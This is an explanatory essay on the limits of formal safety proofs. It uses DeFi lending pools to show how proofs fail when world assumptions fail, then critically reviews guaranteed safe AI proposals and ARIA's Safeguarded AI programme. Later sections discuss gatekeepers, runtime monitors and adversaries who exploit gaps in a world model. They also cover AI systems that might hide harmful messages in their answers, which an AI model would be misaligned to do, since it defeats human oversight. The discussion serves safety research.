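# What Formal Proofs of Safety Can Promise When the World Differs from the Model: Evidence from Decentralised Finance and Guaranteed Safe AI

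## What a proof about a program says, and what it assumes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property in every case that a model of the program covers. Chip makers have relied on it for years, and engineers have applied it to operating systems and other software whose faults are expensive. More recently it has spread to decentralised finance (DeFi), which consists of lending services, exchanges and similar businesses that run as programs on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained jointly by thousands of computers. DeFi programs hold large sums that anyone in the world can try to take, and some of the programs have been formally verified. Their losses therefore provide a record of what happens to verified software when conditions differ from the assumptions in the proof. Researchers who want "guaranteed safe AI" propose using proofs of the same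 general form to establish that AI systems are safe, so the record is also useful outside finance.

A proof about a program begins with a specification, a precise statement of the property to prove. *Formal verification of smart contracts*, a guide on the Ethereum project's website, gives a simple example for a program that transfers tokens, which is that a sender's balance is never lower than the amount the sender asks to transfer. A condition like this, which must stay true however the program is used, is called an invariant.

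Testing checks a program only on the inputs the tester picks, while a proof treats the input as an unknown. The guide gives the example of a function that fails only when its input lies between 5 and 10. A tester might try dozens of numbers and miss that range. A verification tool turns the failing path into two conditions, x > 5 and x < 10, and passes them to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas. If the solver finds a value, such as 7, the developer has a bug to fix. If it shows that no value meets the conditions, the failure cannot occur for any input.

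This reasoning is about a model of the program, which is usually simpler than the program itself. *5 Myths about Formally Verifying Smart Contracts* (2022), by Certora, a firm that verifies DeFi code, gives the example of a square root. Solvers handle square roots badly, so Certora may replace them with "some function that increases when its input does", which can cut the checking time from hours or days to minutes. The proof still covers the real program, as long as the real calculation also increases with its input.

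### Programs that hold money

A smart contract is a program, stored on a blockchain, that holds and moves assets by its own rules. Developers write it in a language such as Solidity, a compiler translates this source code into bytecode, and the network's computers run the bytecode. Normally nobody can change the bytecode at an address, though many projects keep a replaceable program behind a fixed address so they can upgrade it. Users call a contract by sending a transaction, which either completes or changes no balances except to charge the fee.

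A lending pool is a smart contract, or a group of them, that takes deposits and lends them out. It has no means of pursuing a borrower who disappears, so each borrower first hands over collateral, other assets worth more than the loan. The lending protocol Aave is a standard case. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Aave V4 Smart Contracts* (2026) gives the measure that decides whether a position is sound:

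health factor = (sum of collateral factor × value, over all the borrower's collateral) ÷ debt

The collateral factor is the share of an asset's value that counts towards borrowing. When the health factor falls below 1, outsiders may liquidate the position by repaying some or all of the debt and taking collateral worth the amount repaid plus a bonus. These liquidators act independently, to earn the bonus. If the collateral loses value faster than they act, the pool ends up with bad debt, which is loans no longer covered by their collateral.

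The values in the formula come from an oracle, a service that supplies a smart contract with outside data, usually prices. Some oracles gather prices from many trading venues. Others read a price from an automated exchange, a contract that trades two assets from its own stock, called a pool, and sets the price by formula. Liquidity providers supply the assets, receive shares in the pool and earn fees. In a common design, the product of the two amounts stays constant, ignoring fees. If a pool holds 100 tokens and $1,000, the price is about $10 a token. A buyer who takes out 50 tokens must add $1,000, bringing the pool to $2,000 and the price to $40. In a pool a thousand times larger, the same purchase would hardly move the price.

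A flash loan is a loan without collateral that the borrower must repay within the same transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the whole transaction is void. The lender therefore runs little risk, and anyone can borrow a very large sum for the length of one transaction. Flash loans have made false an assumption that a designer might make about people, that only rich traders can place enormous orders.

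### Proof, audit and the "Verified" label

What a proof in this field looks like is easiest to see in an actual report. From August to October 2020 a team worked on the second version of Aave, and Certora's *Formal Verification of Aave’s protocol-V2* (2020) sets out the results rule by rule. Most rules have three parts: a condition before an operation, the operation, and a condition after it. The rule for creating deposit tokens reads, in slightly simplified form:

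{balance of u = b} create x tokens for u {b + x − ε ≤ balance of u ≤ b + x + ε}

where ε is a small allowance for rounding. The prover established this rule on the actual code. It established a different one, that the total supply of tokens equals the sum of all users' balances, only on a simplified version of the code that ignores rounding. A further rule concerned solvency: an operation by a user whose health factor is above 1 should not leave it below 1. Of all the rules this one is perhaps the nearest to what depositors care about, and Certora marked it as not yet formally specified. Somebody who heard only that Aave V2 "was formally verified" would have had no idea of any of this.

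One problem listed in the same report was that liquidating a position with a very low health factor could make the position worse and cost the system money. Certora judged this unlikely in practice because it would take drastic changes in token prices. That was a reasonable assumption about markets, but no prover had checked it.

In an audit, experts review code for errors but do not prove that it has any particular property. ChainSecurity reported three medium-severity and nine low-severity findings in Aave V4, and warned its client that audits are "time-boxed and cannot uncover all vulnerabilities". Certora (2022) argues that a prover, unlike a human auditor, never makes reasoning errors. Even if that is true, the advantage applies only to reasoning from the specification, and an auditor may notice a danger that nobody thought to specify. Aave Labs, which developed Aave V4, organised manual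 review, formal verification, tests with random inputs and a public bug-hunting contest, about 345 days of review in all, and reported that each method produced findings the others had missed. A firm's name on a report does not show which kind of work it did, since Certora's own publications include manual audits, formal verifications and combinations of the two.

The "Verified" label on Etherscan, the most widely used Ethereum block explorer (a website for browsing a blockchain), has nothing to do with either and means that somebody published source code that compiles to the bytecode at that address. *Verifying smart contracts*, also on the Ethereum project's website, distinguishes this "source code verification" from formal verification and notes that "contract verification" usually means the former. A contract can pass even if the published comments and variable names differ from the originals,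 because those do not affect the bytecode. Sourcify's *What is source code verification?* warns that a contract that passes is not necessarily safe to interact with. For example, a contract written to steal from its users could get the label if somebody published its source code.

Specialists also use the word "verified" loosely. It can mean that a program has been checked never to divide by zero, or that all its behaviour has been proved to match a full specification. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick cautions against this looseness and places such claims on two scales: the strength of the property and the distance between the model and reality. A claim can do well on one scale and poorly on the other.

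### The turnstile

A clear treatment of that distance comes from requirements engineering, the study of what software is for and how to write it down. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo requires that nobody enter without paying and that anyone who has paid be able to enter. Wires connect the turnstile to a small computer, which receives a signal when a coin drops or a visitor pushes the barrier, and can send signals to lock and unlock the turnstile. The computer receives no signal that a visitor has gone in.

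So the zoo's first requirement, that entries never exceed payments, refers to entries, which the software cannot observe. Jackson and Zave solve this by using facts about the turnstile. A visitor must push before entering, and must enter before the next visitor can push. A locked barrier does not move. Hydraulic damping keeps at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 milliseconds between that entry and the next push, so two pushes are at least 760 milliseconds apart. From these facts they derive the instruction to lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds once the number of pushes equals the number of coins, which a programmer can implement without knowing anything about zoos.

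Suppose the damper wears out and visitors can push half a second apart. A controller that waits 700 milliseconds before locking still follows its instruction exactly, but the second visitor gets in free. Jackson and Zave prefer a controller that waits, because another coin may arrive in the meantime and make locking unnecessary.

Jackson and Zave write R for the requirement, S for the specification and E for the properties of the environment, and look for an S such that S and E together entail R. By Zave's account the idea matured over a series of papers between 1992 and 2000. For DeFi it helps to begin one step earlier, with the code. Let C be the code, W the environment assumptions, P the property that the prover establishes and R the requirement, what people relying on the system want to be true in the world. P does the job of Jackson and Zave's S, and W that of their E. The whole argument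 for trusting the system then has two steps:

1. C and W together entail P.
2. P and W together entail R.

A verification tool checks the first step, but developers and users tend to make the second in their heads. A proof can therefore require very few assumptions even when the people relying on it assume a great deal, because the second step may depend entirely on an assumption that the first doesn't use.

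Someone has to choose the requirement R before anyone can call an event a failure. Jackson and Zave ask, half seriously, whether the turnstile's real purpose is to admit visitors or to make money for the zoo, in which case the developers might recommend selling the land. For a lending pool, the natural R is that the collateral covers the loans, so that depositors can get their money back.

Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* explains that assumptions in W also differ in reliability. Some follow from laws of nature. Others are hypotheses, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°, or expectations of people, such as that a driver who wants to move off will press the accelerator. Hypotheses and expectations can become false even if the software doesn't change. The paper's running example is a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the natural assumption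 that the driver then wants to go. That assumption can fail because starting the air conditioner also speeds up the engine. Nearly all of a lending pool's assumptions about prices and liquidators are hypotheses or expectations.

### A pool that is $300 short

Take a pool with one proved property: no loan ever brings a borrower's debt above 80% of the reported value of the collateral. If n is the number of tokens that the borrower has posted, p the price that the oracle reports and D the debt, then P is

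{any state} borrow {D ≤ 0.8 × n × p}

A borrower posts 100 tokens as collateral. The oracle reports a price of $10 each, or $1,000 in total, and the borrower takes the full $800 allowed. But the tokens are actually worth $5 each, so selling them brings in only $500 and leaves the pool $300 short. The theorem still holds, because the loan is 80% of the reported value. The proof contains no mistake, and running the prover again would give the same result.

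Let q be the price at which the tokens would actually sell. The collateral covers a full loan when n × q ≥ 0.8 × n × p, so the true price can be up to 20% below the oracle's report without causing a loss. Below that, the shortfall is n × (0.8p − q), here 100 × (8 − 5) = 300. A stricter pool that lent only 50% would have broken even at $5 and lost $100 at $4. A lower lending limit leaves more room for error in W but gives borrowers smaller loans, and any limit above zero still requires some assumption about q.

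The guarantee that matters is that debt never exceeds 80% of the *real* value. This can't be proved because, as Jackson and Zave explain, a specification may mention only events that the machine shares with its environment. The pool's code receives p but has no access to q, just as the turnstile has no wire for entries. A prover can let outside values be anything, a technique that Certora's documentation calls "havoc". The 80% theorem still holds, but because it holds for every reported price, including absurd ones, it offers no protection against an absurd price.

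W must also include the assumption that liquidators act in time, because the code can only offer them a bonus for doing so. Suppose the price report was accurate on the day of the loan, but the price then falls. The health factor starts at 0.8 × 1,000 ÷ 800 = 1, so the first fall takes it below 1 and liquidators may step in. At $8 the tokens are worth what the borrower owes, but the liquidators' deadline comes sooner because of their bonus. At 5%, they expect $840 of tokens for repaying $800, which uses up all the collateral once the price reaches $8.40. They therefore need to act while the price is between $10 and $8.40, and a price that jumps from $10 to $5 overnight skips that range.

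### Four ways to fail with a valid proof

The same pool can lose money in other ways, depending on which part of the two-step argument gives out.

| Failure | What was wrong | In the lending pool |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gap | W was true and P held, but together they did not secure R | The proof limits new loans to 80%, and no rule stops a borrower from taking the collateral back afterwards |
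| World-model error | W was false about markets, people or data | Tokens with a reported price of $10 sell for $5 |
| Composition failure | W was false about another component | The price source can return last week's price, and the pool's code relies on it for a current one |
| Failure of the trusted base | What ran was not C, or the tools and keys behind it failed | Someone with a stolen upgrade key replaces the pool's code |

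The trusted base is everything that must work for the proof to apply to the running system: compiler, hardware, proof tool, keys. It is the first thing to check after a loss, since a theorem about C is irrelevant if something else was running. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is the model for declaring the trusted base openly. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the innermost program of a computer, with an unusually thorough proof. Its developers still list what they take on trust, including the hardware, about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on one family of chips and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel up. On some chips they have removed the compiler from the list by checking its output directly. Certora assumes that the blockchain operates correctly. Etherscan's label helps a little here because it ties the bytecode to the published source, but it would not expose a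 faulty compiler, since recompiling with the same compiler reproduces the fault.

Even if C was what ran, P may have been too weak. seL4's developers concede that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties don't cover. In DeFi, Certora named inadequate specifications in 2022 as the most common reason why proved code still contains errors, though it gave no figures. In the extreme case, the specification is true of every program, as with "if x = 5 then x > 0", which holds whatever the code does with x. More often the rules are sound but an important one is missing. The loss at Balancer, an automated exchange, is an example of such a specification gap.

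Specification gaps are hard to tell from false assumptions, because with hindsight one can always invent an assumption that would have prevented the failure ("borrowers will not take their collateral back") and say that it was violated. W should therefore contain only the assumptions that the developers or verifiers recorded and those that the code plainly depends on, as a pool that reads a price depends on that price being roughly right. If R would still have failed with all of these assumptions true, the case is a specification gap. By this test the $300 loss is a world-model error, because the collateral would have covered the loan if q had been at least 80% of p. No property of the code could have mentioned q, and everyone who put money into the pool was relying on the oracle, so the loss does not show that P, with its word "reported", was too weak. Real projects record this reliance.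 ChainSecurity, for example, lists Aave V4's oracles as "fully trusted to provide accurate prices".

A composition failure is strictly a kind of world-model error, because to any one contract, all other contracts are part of the world. It deserves its own name because the remedy is different. People can read another component's code and often prove things about it, but nobody can prove that a token will find buyers. A failure is therefore one of composition if a careful reading of the other component's code would have shown whether the assumption was true. If the code can't settle it, because the answer depends on prices, liquidity or human conduct, the failure is a world-model error.

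Aave V4 contains assumptions of both sorts. Its central contract, the Hub, holds the assets and lends them to other contracts, the Spokes, without checking whether the people behind a loan are solvent. The Spokes are supposed to check this, and one can read their code to see whether they do. The oracle contract ignores the date on each price and relies on the price sources to make any necessary checks. If a loan went bad because a source let a stale price through, that would be a composition failure. If it went bad because the price, though current and correct, came from a market too thin to sell the collateral in, that would be a world-model error.

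Losses involving prices read directly from an automated exchange can be either composition failures or world-model errors. The exchange's code and current stock determine how far a trade of a given size moves the quoted price, but not how much stock the liquidity providers will leave there next week. If a lender lost money because it misread the pricing formula, the loss is a composition failure. If it understood the formula but expected a deeper market, the loss is a world-model error. Where the published account doesn't show which mistake the lender made, classifying the loss is a matter of judgement.

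## What guaranteed safe AI proposes, and its answer to a wrong world model

The proof about the lending pool could refer only to the reported price, because the code has no access to the true one. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for proofs that cover an AI system's effects on the world as well as its outputs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot rule it out, and that developers of the most capable AI systems should have to meet safety standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

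Under the guaranteed safe AI proposal, a system has three components besides the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee, open to outside audit, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

Dalrymple and colleagues set a condition for each component. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The guarantee must be quantitative. It can be a proof that harm is impossible, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or possibly an estimate that is certain to approach the right limit if the computation runs long enough. The world model must include every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification. Where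 feasible, it should over-approximate these effects, which means allowing for more possibilities than the world contains so that mistakes are on the safe side.

In symbols, let S be the possible states of the world, A the actions open to the system and O the observations it can receive. The world model is then a function

m: S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))

where Δ stands for "probability distributions over" and 𝒫 for "sets of". For each state and action it returns a set of probability distributions over what the system observes and which state comes next. One distribution would be enough if the modellers could put a probability on everything, as they can with dice. The set is there for whatever they can't put a probability on, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, and the verifier has to check the specification against every member of it. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to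 each pairing of a world model with a policy (the rule by which the system picks its actions). The system qualifies if the verifier's result for that number lies within permitted limits.

This changes the two-step argument for trusting a program. For the lending pool, people reasoned in their heads from the property P and the assumptions W to the requirement R. Dalrymple and colleagues want the proof to include that step. They point out that without a world model, one can verify only relations between a program's inputs and its outputs, when one often cares about the relation between inputs and *outcomes*.

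Suppose that in a world model for the pool from the previous section, the true price q is never more than 10% below the reported price p. The pool lends at most 80% of n × p, and the collateral is worth at least 90% of n × p, so it is worth at least 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125 times the debt on the day of the loan. A verifier can then prove that the collateral covers the loan, which nobody could prove from the code alone. If a more cautious modeller allows q to be 30% below p, the ratio drops to 0.875 and the proof fails until the pool lowers its limit to 70%. If the modeller allows any price, the pool can't lend. A model that allows more possibilities is more likely to be true, but the system can safely do less under it.

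### Ranking models and specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it succeeded.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can see inside |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made, such as those in the scientific literature |
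| 3 | One or more causal models with probabilities, possibly machine-made, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of fundamental physics |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world |

Levels 0 and 5 both do without a world model, Level 0 because the developers have not written their assumptions down and Level 5 because they don't need any. The pool's 80% theorem comes close to Level 5 where prices are concerned. But a Level 5 property must hold in every possible world, so it can't include anything that varies between worlds, such as whether the collateral would sell. The scale ranks how secure the premises are, not how much anyone can derive from them, and for a requirement about markets or people a Level 3 model may be the best available.

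Engineers have already written adequate world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, at least where they know or control the operating environment. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this is possible for systems that deal directly with human users, ecosystems or the world economy, so they turn to machine learning for those. One idea is to have language models write the world model as a program that experts can read. Another is to learn it from data, but many learning methods make confident but wrong predictions in new situations. In principle, researchers can avoid this by keeping a probability for every theory that fits the data, but the exact calculation usually takes too long for any computer, so they approximate it.

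The paper concedes in a footnote that Level 4 has a difficulty of its own. Even with a perfect model of physics, researchers could not deduce whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that they would still have to infer from observation.

One system may model different parts at different levels. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of sensors modelled at Level 5 alongside social phenomena that can't be modelled so rigorously. A lending pool would be a similar mixture, since a prover can treat its contract code exactly, but not its traders. If the requirement depends on the traders, the guarantee is only as good as the model of them.

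Specifications also have a scale, from 0 to 7. At Level 0 there is no specification, and at Level 1 a panel of human judges relies on intuition. At Level 2 an AI system that nobody can inspect interprets a specification written in ordinary language. Level 3 consists of hand-written formal rules for limited properties, and the rules for Aave belong here. At Level 4 the rules are in formal logic but rely on neural networks to recognise the human concepts in them. At Level 5 an AI assembles the specification from parts that have all been audited by humans, and at Level 6 people write comprehensive rules by hand. A Level 7 specification would encode everything that humans might want in every context.

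Much of the gap between Levels 3 and 6 comes from the need to define words such as "harm". The paper drafts a definition using causal models, which are equations that describe how some events cause others. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Someone still has to choose the default and put a value on each outcome, which the paper acknowledges would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge" in a complex world model.

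The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and most of it covers kinds of testing. The authors consider the guarantees strong only from Level 8. At Level 9 the verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, and this limit is certain to be correct. In the best case it is zero. At Level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read. Even then the result is relative to the world model. A team could attach a flawless Level 10 proof to a Level 1 simulator, and the guarantee would be only as reliable as the simulator.

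### "Provably impossible"

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), who both later co-authored the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, had made a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems*. They recommend using mathematical proof to control AI systems far more intelligent than people because, however intelligent such a system is, "it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible".

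Tegmark and Omohundro propose that powerful computers run only programs that carry an easy-to-check proof of compliance with agreed rules. Before a drone flew or a DNA synthesiser started, tamper-resistant hardware would check a "provable contract". They describe these contracts as a generalisation of smart contracts, so the record of smart contracts is particularly relevant to their proposal. In their view, anyone who wants an AI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" should impose those requirements formally and run only versions that provably meet them.

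But something provably impossible is impossible only if the proof's premises are true. In the earlier example, if we assume the oracle is never more than 10% wrong, we can prove that the pool never makes a loan that its collateral doesn't cover. If the oracle is 50% wrong one afternoon, the pool makes such a loan despite the proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue the converse, that a system without a proof of safety is unsafe. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they reason, it must be possible to violate a safety property that has no proof, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find out how. But a "model" in Gödel's theorem is any structure that satisfies the axioms, and the structure where the property fails need not be the actual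 world. The argument works for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, because that structure and the actual machine are then the same, but they can differ when a machine deals with an outside world. The pool's code gives no proof that collateral covers the loans, because the oracle is wrong in some possible world, even though it might be right for years in the actual one. Adding the axiom that the oracle is right always makes a proof possible, but that proof doesn't guarantee that collateral covers the loans when the oracle is wrong.

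Their list of open problems includes this gap. They write that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, and that a key challenge is to bound the errors in the approximation and turn those bounds into practical limits on how the system behaves. Dalrymple and colleagues account for the same concern in their definition by accepting limits on the probability of harm.

### Replies to "the model may be wrong"

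Dalrymple and colleagues expected the objection that the world is too complex for an accurate model, and they reply that a model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. If the modellers are unsure which of several theories is right, the verifier can take all of them into account, and the guarantee weakens as the uncertainty grows. This works only for doubts the modellers have, because a possibility that none of them thought of gets no weight.

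Proponents of guaranteed safe AI don't expect anyone to predict human behaviour accurately with a model that people can also understand, so they propose not predicting it at all. The model lists the things each person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for every one of them. In the lending pool, this would mean assuming that liquidators may act at once, late or never. A proof that held even if liquidators never acted would be very strong, but the pool would have to lend so little that the collateral would still cover the loans after any price fall the pool was meant to survive.

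Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, developed this reply further in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, writing that a safety guarantee needs "accuracy, not exactness". A model in which a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be accurate without specifying the temperature at any moment. Similarly, one can calculate the greatest height a swing will reach from its energy, without computing its path. Ammann's most ambitious example is a test of whether a virus can infect people. Instead of simulating the human body, researchers would check each protein of the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, and clear the virus only if no pair could let it in. Because the test over-approximates the danger, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann calls the wider scheme built on this test too hard for current capabilities in various ways. The test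 also depends on premises such as a complete list of the surface proteins and a correct theory of how proteins interact.

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) also reply that many scenarios in which humans lose control assume an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If such an AI is possible, they argue, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too, because a defender can predict whatever an attacker can. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the two sides need different models. An attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, and can choose one whose results are easy to predict, while the defender's model has to be right about every plan the attacker might choose.

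Finally, they observe that the objection applies to any method of making AI safe, because every method depends on beliefs about the world that could be false. A world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit". This is true, and explicit assumptions are useful because a regulator or a rival engineer can challenge them before anything goes wrong. But stating an assumption doesn't make it true. ChainSecurity listed Aave V4's oracles as trusted, for example, but that didn't make them more reliable. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore add a runtime monitor that hands control to a backup system if observations contradict the model.

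### The chance of error per step

How should doubt about the model enter the guarantee? Dalrymple and colleagues give a very simple example. Suppose a proof shows that the system satisfies its specification for n steps in the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. Then in the real world

probability of staying safe ≥ (1 − e)ⁿ

The system is safe for as long as the model is right. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − e, and if it has been right so far, it is right at the next step with probability at least 1 − e. Multiplying these probabilities over n steps gives the formula.

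For n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.37 if e = 0.0001 and about 0.99 if e = 0.000001. A controller that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in less than three hours. At e = 0.000001, its bound is about 0.92 after a day and 0.07 after thirty days. To keep the bound at 0.99 for a year, e would have to be about 3 in 10 billion. These are lower limits on the chance of staying safe, and the real chance may be much higher, since a model can be wrong at some step without anyone being harmed.

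The multiplication is valid only if e limits the chance of error at every step, whatever has happened before, and not just the average chance. If a model is certain to fail exactly once in 10,000 steps, at a random step, its chance of failing at any particular step is 0.0001, as in the first case above, but its chance of completing all 10,000 without an error is zero instead of 0.37.

The example takes e as given, but in practice somebody has to estimate it, and the obvious way is to count the model's errors. If a model has been right for three million steps in a row, one can say with about 95% confidence that e is below 0.000001, provided that future steps are like past ones. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves describe how this assumption can fail in tests of self-driving cars. As human drivers get used to these cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and a million safe miles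 in the past may no longer show that the cars are safe.

Those drivers are only adapting, whereas someone who profits from the model's errors will look for them. Suppose a pool's world model is wrong in one situation in a million. If situations arise at random, e = 0.000001. But if an attacker can find the bad situation and bring it about, the chance of error at the step the attacker chooses is close to 1, and the bound is close to zero even for n = 1. Before flash loans existed, a designer could have counted how rarely anyone without a fortune placed an enormous order in years of trading data, and got a tiny e. That estimate would have become meaningless once flash loans arrived.

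Dalrymple and colleagues make the same argument against relying on tests of AI systems. They write that in adversarial settings there is always a risk that the adversary is better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. But this objection also applies to a value of e that comes from testing the world model, and a proof that relies on that value doesn't remove it.

Something other than counting would have to justify e, perhaps a limit that holds whatever the adversary wants. The damper on the zoo turnstile is such a limit while it works, since no visitor can get through faster by being greedy. The code of another smart contract can be one too, if nobody can change it. Ammann proposes such a limit for AI systems that might hide harmful messages or effects in their answers. Before anyone uses an answer, the system would have to prove that the answer is correct and that no other answer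 is. A system with a harmful goal could then only give the answer or withhold it, a choice that conveys at most one bit of information.

Another answer is an explicit model of the adversary, as in cryptography, where a proof of security covers every attacker with less than a certain amount of computing power. Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's reply, writes that security always needs such a model. If the adversary can attack only through digital channels, proofs about software are enough, but for physical attacks the proofs must cover a defined class of attacker. The real attacker may still fall outside that class. A designer may also argue that an attack would cost more than it could bring in, but this is a hypothesis about people and markets that can become false without any change to the code.

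In all of these cases the doubt is about the model as a whole, so it makes little sense to spread it over steps. Let d be the probability that the adversary can do something the model leaves out. If nothing is missing, the proof holds at every step, so the probability of staying safe is at least 1 − d however long the system runs. With d = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 for ten steps and for ten million, as long as the adversary acquires no new powers in the meantime. This looks better than (1 − e)ⁿ, but d is harder to measure, and its value is somebody's judgement of how complete the model is. A year without an attack is weak evidence that d is small, because the adversary may not have found the gap yet, or may be waiting until there is more to take.

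### The problem moved

Critics of guaranteed safe AI focus on that judgement. Andrew Dickson, whose objections Ammann quotes and answers one by one, argues that proofs will apply at best to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He adds that turning a model into a guarantee also requires data nobody has, detailing the present state of the relevant part of the world, such as a patient's body. His best example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the software.

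In the terms used here, Dickson says that engineers have proved the first step of the argument (C and W entail P) but have never proved the second (P and W entail R) for a system of any physical complexity. He expects AI to help with the proofs but much less with the models and specifications, which are harder. He also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the machine in the proof, which is a question about the trusted base.

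Omohundro replied to Dickson that nobody proposes to verify whatever systems happen to exist. Engineers can design systems to be provably safe, much as they already use design rules to keep bridges and circuits within conditions they understand. He added that physicists have a complete theory of the fundamental laws that govern everyday life, and that engineering models rest on it. His point about design is good, because safety is far easier to prove for a simple system in a controlled environment. His point about physics doesn't answer the objection about data, because even complete laws don't determine the current state of a particular body, city or market, a gap acknowledged in the footnote on toxic molecules. Ammann's answer, that a model made of sets needs only limits on the data, addresses the objection more fully, but it is unclear whether anyone can find limits that are both true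 and narrow enough to be useful in practice.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds puts the objection most briefly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". The developer must now convince everyone that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. He wants formal verification in the portfolio of safety methods, but objects to claims such as that DNA synthesisers should have to prove their products safe for humans, which he thinks would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

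Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had never proposed having a machine work out which DNA is safe. They assume that someone, such as a biosafety board, has drawn up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that no AI can make the synthesiser produce anything not on the list. Their 2023 paper seems more ambitious, as it describes biochemical design systems that make only what is "provably safe for humans". But the narrower version is sensible engineering, and it shows what "moving the problem" means. The property P is that the machine produces only listed sequences. The requirement R is that it produces nothing harmful. P guarantees R only on the assumption that every listed sequence is harmless, and the board is responsible for that assumption.

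So Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem has moved, and whether this is progress depends on how hard the new problem is. A board that can take its time examining a few thousand sequences has an easier job than a guard who must judge each order as it arrives from a possibly hostile AI. For a lending pool, the question changes from whether depositors will get their money back to whether the oracle will be within 20% of the true price and whether liquidators will act in time. These new questions are more precise, but not obviously easier to answer.

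The dispute about feasibility remains open. In the discussion below Ammann's reply, a critic who had been offered co-authorship of the paper called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be both feasible and informative, and asked for a demonstration. Another participant asked what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like. Ammann had already conceded part of this. She said the approach suits fields where the science is solid and chaos does not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but works poorly for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out over large numbers. Averaging does little to protect a lending pool that a single attacker can empty, which also affects whether DeFi is a fair test of the approach.

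### ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

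In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine-learning systems for the programme. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives Dalrymple's reasons. Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the programme's other main project, an open-source toolkit for writing and checking formal models. The toolkit had been for systems that control physical equipment, and ARIA broadened it to include the verification of software and hardware. ARIA wrote that its conviction in the vision "remains unchanged".

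Early in 2026, ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls things like power grids, in favour of cybersecurity. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the physical projects were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service, but that faster progress had since falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Projects from the first round continued to their planned end, and Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who stayed on as technical adviser.

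Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, adds another reason for the changes. A timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would now work on making society more resilient to AI-enabled attacks. None of these documents attributes any of the changes to the failure of world models, and the thesis extends the work on such models. ARIA is paying for a common modelling language that can combine software with physical processes, and probabilities with Knightian uncertainty, and it means to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will need to audit most carefully.

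The programme's first large demonstrations will be in a field that is unusually easy to model. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), limits its claims to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist only of "sending bits through wires". The possible attacks of this kind are bounded and could in principle be described completely, unlike what can happen in a market. ARIA excludes deception of staff, wrongly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks of information from the hardware. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide.

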